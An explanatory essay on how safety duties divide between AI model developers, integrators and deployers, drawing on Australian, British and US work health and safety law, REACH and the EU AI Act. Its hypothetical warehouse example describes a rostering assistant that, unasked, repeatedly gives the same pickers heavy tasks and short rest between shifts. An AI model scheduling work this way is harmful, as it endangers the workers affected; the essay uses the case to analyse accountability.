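# Dividing AI safety duties between model developers and the organisations that deploy their models

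## The AI supply chain and the problem of dividing safety duties

An AI supply chain is the set of organisations that together make an artificial intelligence system and put it to use. One organisation trains a model, which is software that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Other organisations build products on that model, and others buy those products for their own work. Harm usually falls on people at the end of the chain, such as patients or employees, and lawmakers have to decide which organisation should have to prevent it. Work health and safety (WHS) law requires businesses to prevent harm from work, and inspectors enforce it with notices and prosecutions. It has dealt with a similar question for about fifty years, because the firm that designs a machine is seldom the firm that runs it.

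A developer trains a model and makes it available to others. Many of these models are general-purpose, meaning they can do many kinds of task, and are used in many products. An integrator builds an application on someone else's model without necessarily changing the model. A modifier changes the model, for example by training it further on new data (fine-tuning). A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, but writers disagree about this term. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use it for the integrator and call the organisation at the end of the chain the "user". Firms closer to the making of a product are upstream, and firms closer to its use are downstream.

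### A warehouse and its suppliers

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse company uses an AI assistant to assign shifts and tasks. It bought the assistant from a software firm, which built it on an AI laboratory's general-purpose model. The laboratory is the developer, the software firm the integrator, and the warehouse company the deployer. Every evening the assistant reads the next day's orders, the attendance records and the supervisors' requests, then lists who will work when and in which aisle. Although nobody at the three firms asked it to, the assistant starts sending the same few fast pickers to the heavy goods day after day and scheduling them for early shifts right after late ones.

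The laboratory knows how it trained the model, what tests it ran and where the model tends to go wrong. It can retrain the model, restrict access to it or withdraw it. It has the most control when customers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model that the laboratory runs itself. The laboratory can then block prohibited uses by technical as well as legal means, as Brown (2023) notes in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. But the laboratory may not know that a customer is using its model to schedule pickers' shifts. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe AI services whose providers make few checks, if any, on who their customers are or what they intend.

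The software firm writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each request. It also chooses which data reach the model and whether a supervisor must approve a roster before it takes effect. It could add a few lines of ordinary code to reject any roster with less than eleven hours between shifts, but it cannot repair the model itself. Brown expects that such a firm will understand the system at a high level but may lack the specialist skill to monitor the risks or correct underlying errors.

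Only the warehouse company knows where the forklifts run, who has a bad shoulder, and how many near misses there were last month. It can overrule a roster, lower the pace, or stop using the assistant. But Reed and colleagues observe that it may not know which limitations and failures firms further up the chain have already found. The pickers will probably notice the trouble first, since they are lifting the boxes, but they have the least power to change anything.

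If the software firm fine-tunes the model on five years of old rosters, it also becomes a modifier, with more control over how the model behaves and more chance of training it to repeat bad practices from the past. The laboratory's original test results then become a weaker guide to the model in use. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that a modifier can fine-tune a model without knowing how the developer built it. The developer, in turn, may not know that fine-tuning has happened or why. Duties are hard to divide because different firms do different parts of the work. By contrast, a company that builds its AI in-house with its own staff and data has, on Brown's account, the most control and a clear responsibility for the risks.

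### Why the duties are hard to divide

Real supply chains are more complicated than three firms in a row. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 large model providers and ran an automated search for news stories, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026. They used a language model to extract from more than 13,000 documents who supplied, financed, partnered with or regulated whom. The resulting network had about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after they dropped those that rarely appeared. It contains loops, and the same firm can be upstream in one relationship and downstream in another. IBM, for instance, sells its own AI but rents models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one. ByteDance has used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft.

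The individual links look reliable. The researchers tried to check 50 against their sources. They confirmed 45 in full and could not check the source for four of the other five. Coverage is weaker because the search started from the big providers, so the map shows the most links around them and fewer towards the deployers. It also leaves out private deals entirely. A warehouse company that bought a rostering tool would probably be missing, although any injuries would happen there.

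Firms inside the chain also have trouble seeing along it. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, perhaps whom those firms deal with in turn, and little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the firm's "accountability horizon". For example, each organisation in the chain can add its own system prompt, which may change the system's behaviour considerably. According to *Position is Power* (2025), a study of how system prompts produce bias, each organisation can see only what it has added itself.

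Reed and colleagues give several reasons why organisations downstream may not know about risks. Suppliers withhold what they know, most likely to protect commercial secrets. Sometimes a supplier does not realise that it has created a risk. Other risks arise only from the combination of parts, so nobody encounters them until the system is in use. The warehouse could easily have a risk of this last kind. The model might respect rest periods in the laboratory's tests, and the software firm's prompt might reasonably ask for the fastest team on urgent orders. But if every order is urgent in December, the system could assign the same six people to every peak.

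Cobbe and colleagues argue that assessing a risk takes knowledge of how a system was made and where it is used, and that in many cases no single firm has enough of both. They therefore think that risk management, the approach behind much AI regulation, is "arguably not appropriate in this context". That goes too far for some hazards. A supervisor can see that a roster leaves five hours for sleep without knowing anything about machine learning. The argument is much stronger for hazards that show up only across many workplaces, such as a slight tendency to give worse tasks to people with certain names. A single warehouse would have too few cases for anyone there to notice it, and the model's developer would not be checking for it.

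Firms also use contracts to move responsibility along the chain. A large provider depends little on any one customer, but a customer may depend on the provider for its whole product, so the provider can offer take-it-or-leave-it terms. Cobbe and colleagues found that providers reserve the right to change or withdraw a service at will and disclaim accountability for what happens through its use. In the warehouse case, the software firm would accept those terms from the laboratory and write similar ones for the warehouse company. Such a contract may settle who pays, but it doesn't make the warehouse company any better able to fix the model.

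Under European data protection law, providers commonly describe themselves as mere "processors" who act on a customer's instructions. The EU's Court of Justice has consistently decided a firm's role by the facts rather than the contract, but it can only do so when someone brings a case. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, commenting on Cobbe and colleagues, makes the practical objection that replacing standard terms may mean negotiating a great many separate contracts, in supply chains that keep changing.

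A duty placed on one party changes what the others do. If the law makes the warehouse company responsible for everything, the laboratory has less reason to look for rostering hazards. Making the laboratory responsible instead may lead supervisors to stop checking, or the laboratory to forbid the use. A misplaced duty can also lead to false claims of compliance. Cobbe and colleagues read the draft EU AI Act under debate in 2023 as making some customers answerable for how the models they used had been trained and tested. They expected some of these customers, who had no way to find out, to claim compliance anyway.

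Brown offers regulators four considerations for dividing these duties: what information each party can supply, who has or could have the best incentive to deal with a risk, who can deal with it most effectively, and how far contracts can assign the work. These are sensible, but in the warehouse case they point to different firms. The laboratory knows how badly the model handles numerical limits. The warehouse company has the incentive because it pays for sick leave. The software firm has the easiest remedy, since it could write a few lines of code to enforce a rest period and add them for all its customers in an afternoon. A regulator can conclude from these considerations that each firm should do something, but cannot determine how much from them alone.

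### Liability after harm and duties before it

One option is to wait until someone gets hurt and let the courts decide who is responsible. Liability here means legal responsibility for harm already done, and it usually leads to compensation. Suppose one of the six pickers injures her back and sues all three firms. Her first difficulty in suing the laboratory would be foreseeability, since the law generally does not hold people liable for outcomes they could not have anticipated. Wang and colleagues compare makers of general-purpose models to telephone makers, whom nobody holds liable for crimes people plan over the phone.

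The injured person's second difficulty is working out which part failed. In product liability law, every firm in the chain of sale can be liable to her, and the court leaves the firms to divide the damages among themselves. But a firm that supplies a component of a larger product is liable only if the component itself is defective, if building it into the product made it defective, or if the firm took a substantial part in that work. Applying this rule requires telling the component from the product, which is often impossible once a modifier has fine-tuned a model. Wang and colleagues therefore expect longer and more expensive lawsuits. They still do not conclude that developers should escape liability, because developers are few and keep control over the core of the systems they release.

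A preventive duty, by contrast, requires a firm to take precautions, and the firm is in breach if it doesn't, whether or not anyone has come to harm. If the warehouse company had to check its rosters for adequate rest and never did, it would be in breach from the first night, and an inspector could act without tracing an injury to a particular line of a prompt. The drawback is that somebody has to judge in advance which precautions are enough. A legal system can use both methods. In Brown's example, regulators could require fairness tests of a system that assesses mortgage applications, and penalise the bank later if the system still turned out to be biased. The bank might then have to work with its suppliers, possibly all the way up the chain, to meet the requirement.

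WHS law relies mainly on preventive duties, and its modern form goes back to a British committee chaired by Lord Robens, which sat from 1970 to 1972, when about 1,000 people a year were dying at work. The committee's report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), described nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules, including regulations for a lead-making process that no longer existed. The committee thought that detailed rules could not keep up with technology and that they encouraged people to see safety as the state's business, when the main responsibility lay with "those who create the risks and those who work with them". The report led to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 and, a year later, to a national regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, though History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* records that critics have called its underlying philosophy naïve.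 The approach is attractive for AI because AI changes faster than anyone can write detailed rules for it, several firms contribute to each risk, and many deployers are employers who already owe safety duties.

The committee also noticed an imbalance that buyers of AI services might recognise. The law at the time placed many obligations on employers who used machinery and very few on the people who designed and made it, which the committee judged unfair. It wanted a general statutory duty on makers, but acknowledged that designers might struggle to predict what a court would call dangerous, that regulation could slow innovation, and that action against a maker would often be difficult until an accident had happened. In response, it proposed to rely on recognised technical standards and have inspectors pass reports from the users of machines back to the designers.

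That answer may be harder to apply to AI. An inspector can see that a press has no guard before it leaves the maker. But as Wang and colleagues point out, a general-purpose model has no single intended task to test it against before release. Its behaviour also changes with later prompts and fine-tuning.

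## How work health and safety statutes divide duties

Suppose a factory in Australia buys an imported press, a machine that drives a tool down onto sheet metal to cut or shape it. The press has a guard across the front, but a gap at the side lets an operator reach in to clear a jam while the tool is still moving, which could crush or cut their hand. An overseas engineering firm designed the press and another built it. An Australian importer brought it into the country, a dealer sold it, and a contractor installed and wired it. A labour-hire agency supplied one of the operators. All of these businesses can have duties relating to the gap at the same time, and none of them can pass its duty to another.

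Those duties come from Australia's model WHS Act, a template for the country's governments that has no legal effect until a parliament adopts it. The current text is the *Model Work Health and Safety Bill* (2025), published by Safe Work Australia, the national policy body for work safety. AustLII's online copy of the Commonwealth's enacted version, the *Work Health and Safety Act 2011* (2011), has the same numbering for sections 14 to 23. The wording may change because ministers have asked for a review of the model laws, on which Safe Work Australia (2025) has published a discussion paper.

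### The business where the work happens

Section 19 places the primary duty on a person conducting a business or undertaking (PCBU). The term covers companies, partnerships and self-employed people, whether or not they work for profit. So far as is reasonably practicable, a PCBU must ensure the health (including psychological health) and safety of workers it engages or causes someone else to engage, and of workers whose activities it influences or directs. It must also ensure, to the same standard, that its work does not put anyone else at risk, such as a sales representative walking past the press.

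Older Australian statutes based duties on employment. Self-Employed Australia, an advocacy group, explains that lawmakers used the employment relationship to identify who had control, because an employer has a common law right to control an employee. The model Act bases duties on running a business, and its definition of a worker includes contractors, subcontractors, labour-hire staff, apprentices and volunteers. A factory that uses agency workers therefore owes them the same duty as its own staff, because it directs their work. The agency also owes them a duty, because it engaged them.

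Under section 19(3), the duty includes safe machinery, safe systems of work, and any training and supervision that people need. Section 21 adds a duty for whoever manages or controls plant at a workplace. "Plant" is the statutory word for machinery, equipment, tools and their components. The factory should close the gap before anyone uses the press, and train operators to stop the machine before they clear a jam. If it cannot close the gap yet, it can leave the press switched off.

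Individuals also have duties. Under section 27, the factory's directors must exercise due diligence, which includes understanding the hazards of the business and verifying that its safety processes are in use. A court can convict a director whether or not it convicts the company. Under section 28, operators must take reasonable care and follow reasonable instructions. An operator who props the guard open may be in breach, but the factory must still consider why operators keep doing it.

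### Designers, manufacturers, importers, suppliers and installers

Sections 22 to 26 place duties on firms upstream of the workplace. A firm has these duties if its business designs, makes, imports, supplies or installs plant that people will use at a workplace, or could reasonably be expected to use there, even if the firm has had no contact with that workplace and doesn't know which one it is. The ACT Government (2011), introducing the Australian Capital Territory's version of the law, described the model law's further duties as covering people who influence how others carry out work and the integrity of the products they use.

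Under section 22, the designer must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the plant is designed to be without risks to health and safety. The duty protects people who use the press for a purpose it was designed for, and people who carry out any reasonably foreseeable activity connected with that use. The Act's examples include cleaning, maintenance and repair. Presses jam and operators reach in to clear them, so the designer could not defend itself by saying that operators were supposed to stay at the front. The designer must also do whatever calculations and testing the duty requires, and pass on information about the results.

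That wording limits the designer's duty. If the factory used the press to crush scrap drums, a job it was not designed for, the designer's duty might well not cover the injury. The factory's duty under section 19 has no such limit, because it covers whatever work the factory does.

The manufacturer has nearly the same duty under section 23, except that the press must be "manufactured to be" without risks. If the drawings showed a side guard and the manufacturer left it off, the breach is easy to see. Whether it breached the duty is less obvious if it followed a bad drawing. But it must carry out its own necessary tests, and any sensible test of a press would find a gap that a hand can fit through.

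The duty is worded differently for the importer (section 24) and the supplier (section 25). They must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the plant *is* without risks, whoever caused them. They can run the tests themselves or make sure that someone else has run them. The importer in the example might ask for the overseas test report, find that it covers only the front guard, and have a side panel made before selling the first machine.

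The importer bears much of the responsibility here because the designer and manufacturer are overseas. The model Act leaves each jurisdiction to set how far the Act applies outside its borders, and an inspector cannot readily enter a foreign factory. The importer has premises in Australia and chose to bring the machine into the country.

Supply includes resale, lease and hire under section 6, so the dealer is still a supplier if it rents the press out instead. A bank that only finances the purchase is generally not a supplier. The installer has a narrower duty under section 26 not to create risks through the way it installs and commissions the press. If it set the press so close to a wall that operators had to lean across the gap, it would have made the hazard worse. Section 26 does not require it to test the machine's design.

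Under section 15, one business can hold several of these duties at once. A factory that orders the press directly from overseas is an importer as well as a PCBU. If it then cuts a larger opening in the guard to feed longer sheets, it may also take on a designer's duties, because the Act defines "design" to include modifying a design.

### What is reasonably practicable

Nearly all of these duties apply "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 17 requires the duty holder to eliminate a risk if that is reasonably practicable, and otherwise to minimise it. Section 18 defines the phrase as what someone is, or was at a particular time, reasonably able to do after weighing all the relevant matters, five of which it lists.

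The first factor is the likelihood that the hazard or risk will occur. SafeWork NSW, the New South Wales regulator, defines a hazard as a thing or situation that could harm someone, and a risk as the possibility that it will. Here the hazard is the gap, and the risk is that somebody loses fingers in it. The likelihood of that injury depends on how often the press jams and how operators clear it, so a press that jams ten times a shift needs urgent attention.

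The next factor is the degree of harm that might result. A press can cause amputation or crushing, so even a modest likelihood of injury calls for considerable effort. A machine that occasionally pinched a fingertip would call for less.

The third matter is what the person knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the risk and the ways of controlling it. The word "ought" makes this partly an objective test, so a dealer who has sold presses for twenty years cannot use ignorance of side guards as a defence. Under Safe Work Australia's *Interpretive Guideline* on the section, duty holders should look for hazards before an incident and consider how plant failure, misuse, panic or fatigue might add to them. Section 275 allows a court to treat an approved code of practice as evidence of what people know about a hazard, although a firm may show that it met an equivalent or higher standard in another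 way.

The next consideration is whether controls are available and suitable. A fixed side panel is cheap, and any metal shop can make one. It might be unsuitable, though, if it stopped operators from seeing the tool or left them no way to remove a jammed sheet. An interlocked gate, which stops the press when someone opens it, would then be a better choice.

Under section 18(e), a firm considers cost last, only "after assessing the extent of the risk" and the available controls, and must include whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Because cost is weighed against the risk, a poor trading year is a weak excuse for leaving out a side panel, but replacing a whole production line to remove a very small remaining risk might well be grossly disproportionate. The section gives no formula or ratio, so the same words can cover both a press and a chemical store, but a firm cannot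 be certain in advance that it has done enough.

Because the test applies "at a particular time", the importer's conduct this year is judged by what it knew, or should have known, this year, even if engineers discover next year that presses can fail in a new way.

Because these duties are preventive, failing to comply is enough for a Category 3 offence under section 33. If the failure exposes someone to a risk of death or serious injury, it becomes a Category 2 offence under section 32, and gross negligence or recklessness about that risk can make it Category 1 under section 31. Before indexation, the maximum fines for a company are $700,000 for Category 3, $2.09 million for Category 2 and $10.425 million for Category 1. The factory could therefore be guilty of a Category 2 offence as soon as it ran the press with the gap open, even if no one was injured.

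### Several duty holders and one risk

Three provisions stop the firms involved with the press from passing their duties to others. Under section 14, nobody can transfer a duty. Under section 16, several people can have the same duty at once, and each must meet the required standard even if another is also meeting it. Section 272 voids any contract term that purports to exclude, limit or modify a duty under the Act, or to transfer it to someone else.

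The factory and the installer can still divide tasks, for example by agreeing that the installer will fit the missing panel. But if the panel is never fitted, the contract does not excuse the factory. Section 272A also makes it an offence to buy or sell insurance against the resulting fine without a reasonable excuse.

Firms with a concurrent duty, such as the duty to guard the press, each hold the whole duty rather than a share of it. They cannot all do the same things, so section 16(3)(b) requires each firm to discharge its duty to the extent that it has the capacity to influence and control the matter.

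The designer of the press can change the drawing, which will change every machine built from it. The importer can demand a corrected guard or refuse the shipment. The dealer may have no say over the design, but it has influence because it can ask the importer for a panel or decline to sell the machine without one. The installer can report the problem before switching on the power. The factory can't alter the next machine made overseas, but it fully controls whether anyone works at this one. "Influence" matters in this test because it covers firms that could not fix the problem alone.

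Suppose the dealer leases the press to the factory, and the lease forbids the factory to alter it. The factory cannot rely on the lease to argue that it had no control, because section 16(3)(b) also counts the capacity a firm would have had "but for an agreement or arrangement purporting to limit or remove that capacity". The sensible way to apply this is to imagine the lease without the ban. The factory could then have welded a panel over the gap, so the law treats it as having had that power. In practice it must get the dealer's consent or stop using the press. Section 16(3)(b) does not give a firm a capacity it would never have had, so the dealer does not gain a power to redesign presses because some other contract is silent about it. Section 46 also requires the same firms to consult one another about the risk.

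Under this design, an inspector can pursue whichever firm is within reach, and no firm can be sure that another's competence will protect it from liability. The drawback is that firms may duplicate checks and sometimes produce paperwork that nobody reads. It therefore matters how much a firm may leave to a specialist, a question the High Court of Australia has considered in a case from the poultry industry.

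### How far a firm may rely on a specialist

Baiada Poultry processed chickens at a plant in Victoria. It contracted DMP Poultech to catch birds at growers' farms and load them in crates onto a trailer by forklift, and Azzopardi Haulage to drive the trailer back to the plant. One evening in December 2005, a DMP worker without a forklift licence was moving the stacked crates at a farm. A steel frame holding the crates got stuck, and he asked Mario Azzopardi, the haulage firm's principal, to help free it. No Baiada employee was there when another frame fell on Azzopardi and killed him.

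Prosecutors charged Baiada under Victoria's Occupational Health and Safety Act 2004, alleging, among other things, that it had provided no system to keep people on foot away from the forklift and had not told drivers to stay in their vehicles. Baiada argued that it had no right to control the forklift and could rely on competent, experienced subcontractors. A jury convicted it. The trial judge had not told the jurors that the prosecution had to prove that hiring the subcontractors was not enough. A majority of the state's Court of Appeal upheld the conviction despite that error, reasoning that the danger was obvious, the precautions were common sense and giving instructions would have cost very little.

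In *Baiada Poultry Pty Ltd v The Queen* (2012), the High Court of Australia unanimously set the conviction aside and ordered a new trial. Four of the five judges, writing jointly, accepted that a company might have the legal right to instruct its contractors. But they said this right showed only that the company could give instructions, not that giving them, or checking that contractors obeyed them, was a reasonably practicable way of making the work safe. They also noted that the Court of Appeal had not considered how Baiada would do the checking, what it would cost, or how likely the accident was.

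The fifth judge, Heydon, went further. He gave the example of householders who know nothing of either trade and hire an electrician and a plumber to work near each other. He reasoned that a safety lecture from the householders would probably annoy both workers, and that relying on the experts would be more practicable. He added that DMP had clear safety procedures of its own, and that a duty holder need only provide one of the reasonably practicable safe working environments, not necessarily the safest.

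In Baiada, the High Court of Australia did not acquit the company. The joint judgment accepted that the evidence would have allowed a properly directed jury to convict, but held that it did not compel a conviction. It also rejected the idea of an "entitlement" to rely on contractors. Hiring a specialist is part of the evidence about what was reasonably practicable, and the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that more was required. The prosecution told the Court in its submissions that Baiada had sent DMP safety directives after the death, which referred to loading policies it already had. On the joint judgment's reasoning, such directives show that a step was open to Baiada, but do not by themselves show that omitting it was a breach.

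The case also arose under a Victorian statute that differs from the model Act. The Victorian duty extended to contractors only in matters the employer controlled, or would have controlled without an agreement to the contrary. However, both statutes list much the same factors for deciding what is reasonably practicable, and *Can you trust your independent contractor with Work Health and Safety obligations?*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, treats the judgment as guidance for the model laws.

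For the press, how far the factory can reasonably rely on others seems to depend on what the factory can see. If the installer wires an interlock wrongly inside a sealed control box, a factory with no electrical engineers has done a good deal by choosing a qualified contractor and asking for a test certificate. But anyone standing next to the machine can see a gap at the side of the guard, and the factory's operators know how often they reach in.

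### The written undertaking in Britain

Section 6 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which followed the Robens report, sets out the duties of designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers. Under section 6(1), each must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that an article for use at work is safe whenever someone at work is setting, using, cleaning or maintaining it. Each must also test the article where necessary and inform the people it supplies. Section 6(2) requires designers and manufacturers to carry out any research needed to discover and reduce the risks. Installers have their own duty in section 6(3).

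Unlike the model Act, the British wording does not tie safety to the purpose of the design. Section 6(10) instead limits the duty by disregarding any risk that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The designer's duty in Britain therefore more clearly covers an operator's odd but predictable use of the press. The British duty is narrower in another respect, because section 6(7) confines it to matters within the duty holder's control and does not mention influence.

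The largest difference is section 6(8), which relieves a supplier of its duty under section 6(1)(a) if the buyer undertakes in writing to take specified steps that will make the article safe. For example, a British manufacturer might sell a bare press to a car-parts company that will enclose it within an automated line, where a standard guard would get in the way. If the buyer signs a document promising to build a fence with interlocked gates around the line before anyone switches it on, the manufacturer can lawfully supply the press without a guard.

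Several conditions limit this relief. The written undertaking must specify steps that are sufficient, so far as is reasonably practicable, to make the article safe, so a clause stating that the buyer "accepts all responsibility for safety" would not be enough. The undertaking relieves the manufacturer only of the duty to ensure safe design and construction, and only to the extent that is reasonable given its terms. The manufacturer must still test the press where necessary and inform the buyer about it, including when it later learns of a serious risk.

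The importer of a press gets less relief. Section 6(8A), added in 1987, prevents an importer from using either the control limit or an undertaking to escape its duties over what a foreign designer or manufacturer did. If the poor guard came from the overseas drawings, the British importer remains answerable for it, even if the drawings were outside its control or the factory has signed a promise to replace the guard. This express rule has much the same effect as the Australian wording, which makes the importer ensure the plant "is" without risks.

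The model Act's duties for designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers have no equivalent of section 6(8), and section 272 would void a term that tried to relieve one of them of its duty. A buyer's firm promise to build a fence might still affect what was reasonably practicable for the supplier, but the supplier would keep the duty, and a prosecutor could try to prove that relying on the promise was not enough.

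The British rule works well where the buyer does the final engineering, because it records who will do what and assigns the work to the firm that can do it. Its weakness is that a large supplier could use its bargaining power to make the undertaking a condition of sale, and a small workshop could sign without the skill to carry it out. The requirement that the steps be specific and sufficient offers some protection, but only if someone reads the document before the press is used.

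### Employers alone in the United States

American law divides the duties differently. The general duty in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 falls on "each employer", which must give its employees a workplace free from recognised hazards that are causing, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Duties of employers and employees*, 2021). Employers must also comply with the government's standards, and employees must follow the rules that apply to their own conduct. None of these duties mentions the people who design, make or import machines.

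The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), confirmed what this means for machinery when it answered a question about a press brake, a machine that bends sheet metal. OSHA (1982) replied that it regulates employers, not manufacturers' products, and that a manufacturer has no obligation to notify owners of the agency's requirements. The machine-guarding rule applied to the employer whatever the age of the machine. Chemicals are a partial exception, since OSHA requires distributors to pass safety data sheets to employers. For the imported press, the factory would be the only firm in the chain with a duty under the Act to close the gap, apart from any other employer whose own staff worked at the press.

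The 1982 letter said that "the needs and economics of the marketplace" would lead manufacturers to build machines that complied anyway. Three years later Richard Bunn, a Florida manufacturer of package-tying machines, described the opposite. After the federal safety rules came in, his company chose to guard its machines fully, top and bottom. Two Japanese competitors sold machines that he described as copies of his, but without full guards, and he complained to his congressman that this made his own more expensive by comparison. He had a commercial interest, and asked for help with import duties in the same letter, so his account is limited evidence. But it is plausible that a buyer would choose the cheaper machine, especially if it did not expect an inspector.

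White (1985), replying for the agency, explained that the guards the machine needed would depend on its design and the employee's resulting exposure, not its country of origin, and that the employer had to provide them. An employer who bought the cheaper machine would save less than it expected, because it would also have to pay for guards. To correct the fault, though, the agency would have to deal with each customer in turn. Under section 24 of the model Act, or section 6 in Britain, an inspector could start with the importer and deal with the guards on every machine still in its warehouse.

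## Duties to pass on information and to consult

The dealer in the press example can refuse to sell a machine with a gap in its guard only if it knows about the gap. Work safety statutes therefore supplement concurrent duties by requiring firms to pass on what they know and to consult one another. The EU AI Act has similar provisions. The two broadly agree on what information should be passed down the supply chain with a product. They differ more over what users must report back, and over hazards that appear after the sale.

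### What a maker hands over with a machine

Under section 22(4) of the Australian model Act, a designer must give adequate information to everyone who receives a design to carry it out. The information covers each purpose the designer had in mind, the results of the calculations and tests that the Act requires, and any conditions that people must observe for the plant to be safe. Sections 23 to 25 put the same duty on manufacturers, importers and suppliers towards the firms they supply. For buildings, Acumen's *Safety in design FAQs* advises Australian architects to issue their safety report with the plans to the client, the certifier or council, and the builder.

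The test results may be the most useful item, because a reader can see from them what the maker did not test. If the documents for the press record only a test of the front guard, an attentive importer knows to check the side.

Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* is similar on this point. Section 6(1)(c) requires makers and suppliers of an article to make sure the firms they supply have adequate information about the use it was designed or tested for, and about the conditions for using, cleaning and dismantling it safely. For substances, section 6(4)(c) also requires information about the results of relevant tests.

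British and Australian law differ on information that emerges after supply. Under section 6(1)(d), a British supplier must send revised information without being asked, so far as is reasonably practicable, once it becomes known that something gives rise to a serious risk. In Australia, section 22(5) and its counterparts oblige the designer or supplier to give current information *on request*. An Australian supplier that did not disclose a newly discovered danger might well breach some other duty, but its information duty applies only if a customer asks, and a factory that bought a press six years ago and has had no trouble with it has no reason to ask.

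Under section 6(10) of the British Act, anyone deciding whether a maker met its duty to make an article safe must also take into account any relevant advice the maker gave. This is sensible for hazards that no designer can remove, but it gives makers some reason to print a warning instead of fitting a guard that would have worked.

### Consulting other firms and workers

A leaflet passes information in only one direction, and some hazards come to light only when two firms share what they know. Section 46 of the model Act therefore requires everyone with a duty over the same matter to consult, cooperate and coordinate with the others, so far as is reasonably practicable. Mondaq's *Consultation an overview*, a legal article from the time the law was new, calls this "horizontal engagement" and compares it to the rules in rail safety law for firms whose operations meet. The aim is to find gaps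 between duty holders.

The amount of consultation needed depends on the setting. Safe Work Australia says that two contractors working together can talk as part of the day's work, while the owner of a large shopping centre may need written agreements and safety committees to consult the shops. It tells businesses to start consulting as soon as they know that another duty holder is or will be involved. Businesses can write the resulting arrangements into a contract, but Safe Work Australia cautions that each keeps its own duty.

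That guidance depends on the firms knowing about each other. The factory and the installer meet on the shop floor, but the overseas designer of the press has probably never heard of the factory. Section 46 seems to require no more of two firms so far apart than that each answer when the other writes. An AI laboratory with many thousands of customers would be in much the same position as the designer.

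Section 47 requires a business to consult workers whom a safety matter directly affects, or is likely to affect. Under section 48 it must share the relevant information with them, give them a reasonable chance to raise issues and contribute to the decision, take their views into account, and tell them the outcome. Section 49 lists when the business must consult, including when it assesses risks or proposes changes that may affect safety. Workers cannot veto the decision, but in the warehouse the company would have to consult the pickers before it switched on the rostering assistant, and a picker could point out that the "short" aisle holds the forty-kilogram boxes.

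The model Act also requires a business to notify the regulator after a death, a serious injury or a dangerous incident. Safe Work Australia reports that an amendment in December 2025 clarified and expanded these rules. The notice does not go to the firm that designed the machine, so the designer learns of the accident only from the regulator, the customer or news reports.

### Safety data sheets and the message back

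The chemicals industry has the most developed system for passing on safety information, perhaps because chemical hazards are often invisible. The main document is the safety data sheet, a standard form that identifies a substance, its hazards, how to handle it safely and what to do after a spill. In Europe the rules come from *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH. DGUV's *Safety data sheet*, a guide from the German accident insurers, explains that a manufacturer, formulator or importer must prepare a sheet when it supplies a downstream user with a dangerous substance or mixture, a substance that persists and accumulates in living things, or a substance on the official list of candidates for authorisation.

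Title IV, *Information in the Supply Chain*, requires the supplier to provide the safety data sheet free of charge no later than the first delivery. The supplier must update it "without delay" when new information on hazards or protective measures appears, and must send the dated revision to everyone it has supplied in the previous twelve months. Ireland's Health and Safety Authority's *Questions and Answers* adds that a revised sheet must identify what the supplier has added, deleted or changed, so a factory manager can read the changes without rereading the whole sheet.

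A firm that mixes a chemical into its own product must compile its own safety data sheet for the uses it has identified, drawing on the relevant information in its supplier's sheet rather than just passing that sheet on. For example, a paint maker that buys a solvent uses the supplier's information about the solvent to produce safety information about spraying the paint. An integrator in an AI supply chain has roughly the same job.

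REACH also requires companies to pass information up the supply chain. Article 34, *Duty to communicate information on substances and mixtures up the supply chain* (2020), obliges any actor in the chain to tell the next one up about new information on hazardous properties, "regardless of the uses concerned". Actors must also report anything that casts doubt on the protective measures in the safety data sheet, though only for identified uses. Distributors must pass these reports on. For example, a body shop that finds the recommended gloves dissolve in a week must tell its supplier, and the report should be passed up the chain until it reaches the manufacturer.

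Practice falls short of the law. *Chemical Industry Takes 20 Months to Update Safety Documents*, by SDS Manager, a firm that sells software for handling safety data sheets, covers 8,611 combinations of a sheet and a substance that EU authorities had listed as being of very high concern. It reports that suppliers had never revised the sheet in 61.6 per cent of them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

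The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU's AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postpones the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Council of the EU, 2026). The employment list includes tools that allocate tasks based on workers' individual behaviour, so the warehouse's rostering assistant would very likely count as high-risk. Under the Act, the software firm would be its "provider" and the warehouse company its deployer.

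Article 13, which the Omnibus left alone, requires a high-risk system to come with instructions for use. These must set out the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the provider tested it for, the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and the human oversight it needs. The list covers much the same ground as section 22(4), which deals with purpose, test results and conditions. Article 26(1) gives the instructions more force than a machine's manual has in work safety law, because deployers must take measures to use the system as instructed. A provider could write "a supervisor must check every roster" and so create work for the warehouse company.

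One step further up the supply chain, Article 53 has applied since August 2025 to organisations that put general-purpose models on the market. They must keep documentation up to date and make it available to firms that intend to build on the model. The documentation must give those firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and contain at least the items in Annex XII. These include the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture, size, accepted formats and licence, and the type and origin of its training and test data. Annex XII does not list test results or known ways the model fails. A developer could therefore cover every item without telling the integrator how often the model miscounts hours, although the general requirement on limitations arguably demands more.

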